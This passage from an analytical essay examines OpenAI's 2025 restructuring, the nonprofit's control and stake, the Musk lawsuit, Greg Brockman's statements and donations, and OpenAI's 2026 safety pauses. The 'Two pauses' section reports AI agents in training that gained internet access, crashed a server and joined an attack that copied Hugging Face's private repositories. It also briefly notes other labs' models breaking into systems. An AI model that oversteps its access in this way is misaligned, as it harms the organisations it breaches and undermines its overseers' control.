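The attorneys general obtained the safety provisions as conditions for not objecting to the recapitalization. The most important, described in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a director. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.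 The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or of mission, or gives up its sole right to appoint the company's directors.

These powers are considerable, and the December 2024 plan had none of them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several public-interest advocates, calls the result a substantial improvement on that plan but a step down from the 2019 structure. It makes a few specific complaints:

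- The mission has priority only on safety and security, so it doesn't clearly cover matters such as lobbying.
- A document that OpenAI has not published apparently sets out the committee's exact powers.
- Apart from Kolter, the same people initially sat on both boards. The Foundation's directors would therefore have to dismiss themselves.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and they no longer do.

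Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft's access, including to AGI, lasts until 2032.

The overlap between the boards is the most serious of these problems, because the Foundation's main means of control on matters other than safety is its power to appoint and dismiss directors. OpenAI argued that shared directors would avoid fragmented governance. The attorneys general required a second Foundation-only director within a year and yearly training for the shared directors in their separate duties, though training seems a modest remedy for a conflict of interest.

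Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen went further. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 is arguably a counterexample, but a weak one, since it lasted only five days. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher and former OpenAI employee, to its board. This partly meets the request in Not For Private Gain for a new director with relevant expertise.

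### Who gets the surplus?

Bret Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, defended the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone*. He wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" and that its wealth would grow with the company. It planned to spend $25 billion, at first on health and making society more resilient to AI. Under the old terms, the nonprofit reportedly had an ordinary stake of only about 2%, and it might have waited decades for profits above the caps or never received any.

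A rough calculation shows what the nonprofit gained and lost. Let C be the most that all the capped investors and employees could receive, and P the total the company eventually earns for its owners. Leaving aside the 2% stake, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old terms until P passed C, and P − C after that. Under the new terms it receives 0.26 × P, if its share stays at 26%. The new terms therefore give the nonprofit more if P is below about 1.35 times C, and less if P is above that.

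Suppose C is $1 trillion. If the company earns $1 trillion, the nonprofit gets $260 billion under the new terms and nothing under the old. If it earns $10 trillion, the nonprofit gets $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. So the new terms leave the nonprofit better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if it does astronomically well. Brockman said in 2019 that astronomical success was "the case that we're optimizing for" (36:23).

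The warrant returns some of the difference by giving the Foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI has not said how many shares, so outsiders can't work out how good the deal was. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the company. Not For Private Gain worries that the warrant rewards fast growth, giving the Foundation a reason to favour speed when its safety committee should be cautious.

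OpenAI's best defence is that the nonprofit's right to profits above the cap was worth nothing unless the company could afford to keep going. If investors would have refused to put up hundreds of billions of dollars under a cap, the nonprofit would probably never have received the large share of profits it gave up. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI never published the caps it offered to later investors.

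### Plans for a stock-market listing

Ordinary shares also make it much easier to take OpenAI public. The company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, when it was worth $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September Altman ruled out a listing that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of the work still to do on safety and with governments (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He said the window for a listing had been pushed to 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI was still private in December 2026.

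A stock market listing could weaken the Foundation's control. Not For Private Gain found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. They can remove no more than a third of the board in any year, and the Foundation chooses the replacements. If the Foundation opposes a removal while it holds 26% of the votes, about nine-tenths of the other shareholders' votes are needed to pass it. If new share sales cut the Foundation's holding to 15%, just under four-fifths would be enough.

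## Did OpenAI put the mission before its own success?

Brockman told Lex Fridman that OpenAI's "true mission" was for AGI "to go well for humanity", not to build AGI itself (31:41). He tried never to describe the goal as just building AGI, because the AGI had to be safe and somebody else might build it (32:05). He admitted that this conflicted with the competitive mindset a startup needs, and called it "a very delicate balance" (31:54).

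This is easy to say, but Brockman also said things that can be checked. He wanted people at OpenAI to take actions "that maybe are worse for them, but are better for the charter" (39:05). He said OpenAI would help a responsible leader instead of trying to overtake it. He also wanted governments involved, though not yet as regulators.

### The 2017 journal and the $30 billion stake

Brockman's motives came up in court in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit went to trial. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of unjust enrichment and of breach of charitable trust, which means diverting money given for a charitable purpose. He accused Microsoft of helping them. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion paid to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure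 undone. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts.

The dispute went back to 2017. By then the founders believed they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk testified that his co-founders would not give him a fair share of the for-profit arm. Altman and Brockman testified that he demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI when they refused, and tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla. Musk left the board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI.

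Musk's lawyers had obtained the journal Brockman kept in those years. In 2017 he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports. In another entry he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

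OpenAI did start a for-profit without Musk, but that was a year after he left. Whether this was the act Brockman had condemned depends on who ended the partnership, and the jurors heard two incompatible accounts of that. The entry about $1 billion shows that Brockman was thinking about money in the year the founders were arguing over a for-profit, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because a founder can think about his own wealth without sacrificing anything for it.

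Brockman became far richer than he had imagined. Newsday (2026) reports that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that was about 3.5% of the company. In 2019 he had used a "pretty successful startup" as his comparison (36:20). Hardly any such startup makes a co-founder $30 billion, but OpenAI had abolished its profit cap since the interview.

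Brockman replied that "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). He said that when he received the stake in 2018, there was no sign that OpenAI would succeed financially. He also said the founders had agreed from the beginning to have a for-profit arm, which is hard to reconcile with the founding announcement he signed in 2015. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether the stake contradicted Brockman's duty to humanity. Brockman said no, because OpenAI had built "the most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history".

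The nonprofit's holding in the company is indeed worth close to $200 billion. Molo also asked why Brockman had not given most of his fortune to the nonprofit. Giving away $29 billion would have left him with roughly the $1 billion he had written about in 2017. Brockman gave an innocent enough explanation of how he got the stake, but his testimony doesn't show that he accepted a worse outcome for himself for the sake of the Charter, which was the standard he had set.

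### What the jury decided

On 18 May, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed all the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The law allows three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust. Musk filed on 5 August 2024, so the jurors had to decide, in effect, whether he had known enough to sue before August 2021. Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know about it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit in 2019. The jurors agreed with OpenAI on the timing and never considered whether anyone had breached a trust.

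The verdict therefore neither clears nor condemns Brockman. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jurors had found Musk's accounts were "stories, not facts", but the jurors could have voted the same way even if they thought OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Molo said the evidence of a breach was strong, but no jury has tested that claim. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn factual findings.

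Critics also point to OpenAI's mission statement. Brockman had insisted that the goal was "not just AGI, it's safe AGI" (32:15). Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, with no mention of safety. This was the last of the changes counted in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). However, OpenAI still promises in its Charter to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and the 2025 settlement still puts the mission first on safety issues. How OpenAI behaves in a race is better evidence of its priorities than the wording of its mission statement.

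### The promise to help a rival

Brockman worried about the period just before the first AGI is built. He compared it to the race to build self-driving cars, which he said creates "huge amounts of pressure to get rid of safety" (41:02). Several teams see how to reach the goal, and each fears it will lose if it takes the slower, safer route, so they all take the fast one.

His remedy was the commitment to assist. If someone else was ahead, he said, "we're not going to try to leapfrog" (41:33), and OpenAI would help them succeed as long as they shared its mission. A leader who believes this promise no longer has to hurry to stay ahead of OpenAI, but if four other labs are also chasing, the leader still has good reason to rush. Brockman saw this problem and said the commitment "can't just be unilateral" (41:47).

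In the Charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project on these terms:

- The project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious".
- It must come close to building AGI before OpenAI does.
- OpenAI will settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

The Charter is still in effect. Its commitment to assist a rival project would have lapsed by default under the 2024 restructuring plan, according to Not For Private Gain, but the 2025 settlement kept it. In the memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI agreed that the new company would publish the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. This protection is fairly weak, because the memorandum requires notice of changes to the mission but not to the Charter.

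OpenAI now gives much less prominence to its promise to step aside for a rival. *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as one of the ways OpenAI's structure encouraged a good outcome. In April 2026 Altman published new principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present. The promise is not among them, as index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* points out. In September Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe any preparations it had made.

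Another lab may now meet the conditions. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, ranked OpenAI's best model second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Brockman speaks of an AGI era. If he is right, it is hard to deny that a lab with models as good as OpenAI's has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

The other conditions leave OpenAI more discretion, and a company that doesn't want to stop competing could always find one that its rival fails. A narrow lead on a general index is weak evidence that Anthropic will reach AGI first, especially when the labs keep overtaking one another. OpenAI also decides for itself who counts as safety-conscious. Anthropic is a plausible candidate, but its models too have broken into other organisations' systems.

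In OpenAI's defence, the Charter's promise suits a race with one clear leader, but several labs are now close together. If OpenAI alone stopped, the rest would carry on. This matches what Brockman said in the interview about unilateral commitments, but the Charter does not make OpenAI's promise depend on a promise from anyone else.

### Two pauses

OpenAI did slow down twice in 2026, both times after its own models had accessed systems they shouldn't have. The first episode began in May, when models in training gained access to the internet. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the AI agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and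 copied several of its private code repositories. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible.

Resuming after three days looks like the haste Brockman had warned about, though OpenAI hasn't shown what part competition played in the decision. In *What it's like to be a founder of the most high-stakes startup*, Shontell (2026) asked Brockman in July what had surprised him most. He said the incident mattered less than how capable models in general had become, and he wanted to get the models to people defending their systems. He also spoke of OpenAI's "extreme focus on AI safety" and mentioned another model that the company had taken down and given more safeguards.

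On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its training while it added safeguards. It suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI announced Astra to the public two days later.

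*Managing frontier AI risk* explains that in the second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. During the pause, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. He also backed the call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the whole industry to slow down. So did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

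The pauses lasted ten and eleven days and followed accidents that better precautions might have prevented. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI had promised to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but was still working out the safeguards when Astra reached it.

Even so, a lab that stops its largest training run while its rivals keep going makes a real sacrifice. Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, also testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for two models to be delayed and that nobody had pushed back. These are the best examples of OpenAI putting its mission first, although OpenAI hasn't explained what the committee was worried about. Altman's support for a joint slowdown also fits Brockman's view in 2019 that restraint has to be mutual.

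### "It is the time for measurement"

Brockman told Lex Fridman that governments had to be part of the answer, but it was "not the time for regulation" (42:50). He wanted bodies such as NIST, the US standards institute, to find out what AI could do and how fast it was improving. Existing regulators could deal with particular uses, such as self-driving cars. For AGI, he suggested measuring first and then thinking about rules, because it is easy to "smother a budding field" (44:36). He expected this advice to change but couldn't say when.

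This was a reasonable view in 2019, when even OpenAI couldn't predict what a larger model would do. But Brockman didn't say what result would justify regulation, so a company could agree with him and still say indefinitely that it was too early to regulate. The rating of Astra is the sort of measurement he had in mind, though it has the drawback that OpenAI rated its own product.

By June 2026 the company's public position had changed. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) supports "thoughtful regulation, rigorous testing of powerful AI systems, strong safety standards" and public accountability. Two days later OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that began with safety.

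OpenAI promised less where the law could punish it. In May it had published a second set of safety rules to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and California can penalize it for breaking them. Not For Private Gain calls these rules a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. They mostly cover models that OpenAI releases, not those it uses internally, and under them OpenAI "may" seek outsiders' input but doesn't have to. Most companies' lawyers would advise such caution in a document that a state can enforce, but it also shows why critics don't want to rely on voluntary promises.

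### Brockman and Leading the Future

Brockman's political donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's support for regulation. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the group's aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI. Its other founding donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the group campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter rules or a halt to new data centres.

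One of the first targets of the super PAC Leading the Future was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports, citing The Intercept, that Leading the Future and its main opponent, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, who lost in June.

Brockman explained his giving in a December 2025 post, writing that the government must work with "builders, researchers, and entrepreneurs" so that the United States develops AI responsibly and stays competitive (quoted in Business Insider, 2026). His most plausible defence is that someone can want strong national rules and still oppose a different law in every state. The Business Index's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman Wants AI Safeguards Yet His $25 Million Backs Candidates* (2026) similarly describes the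 real fight as one over who writes the rules. In May Brockman said he disagreed with some of the committee's spending, but his $25 million pays for its campaigns as they are, including the one against Bores.

OpenAI said in its June statement that Brockman had donated in a personal capacity, and that the company did not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations. This may be literally true, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had told WIRED that he helped set up Leading the Future and generally advised Brockman on his political giving.

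Leading the Future had expected another $25 million from the couple in early 2026. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman told staff in a June Slack message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible about the distraction. The news came out only on 30 September. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, attributes his decision to pressure from OpenAI's staff. In July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival committee.

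In 2019 Brockman had said it was "super easy for anyone to pull me aside" (40:22) and object. This time his colleagues did object, and he listened, although his first $25 million was already in the campaign. He presented the decision as a way to end a distraction and did not say he had changed his mind about regulation.

In October, Brockman and five other technology executives signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. According to *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*, from the Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, they agreed to accept independent audits and to prevent AI from getting into systems unexpectedly. Independent audits would go further than the measurement Brockman recommended in 2019, because OpenAI would no longer be the only judge of its own models.
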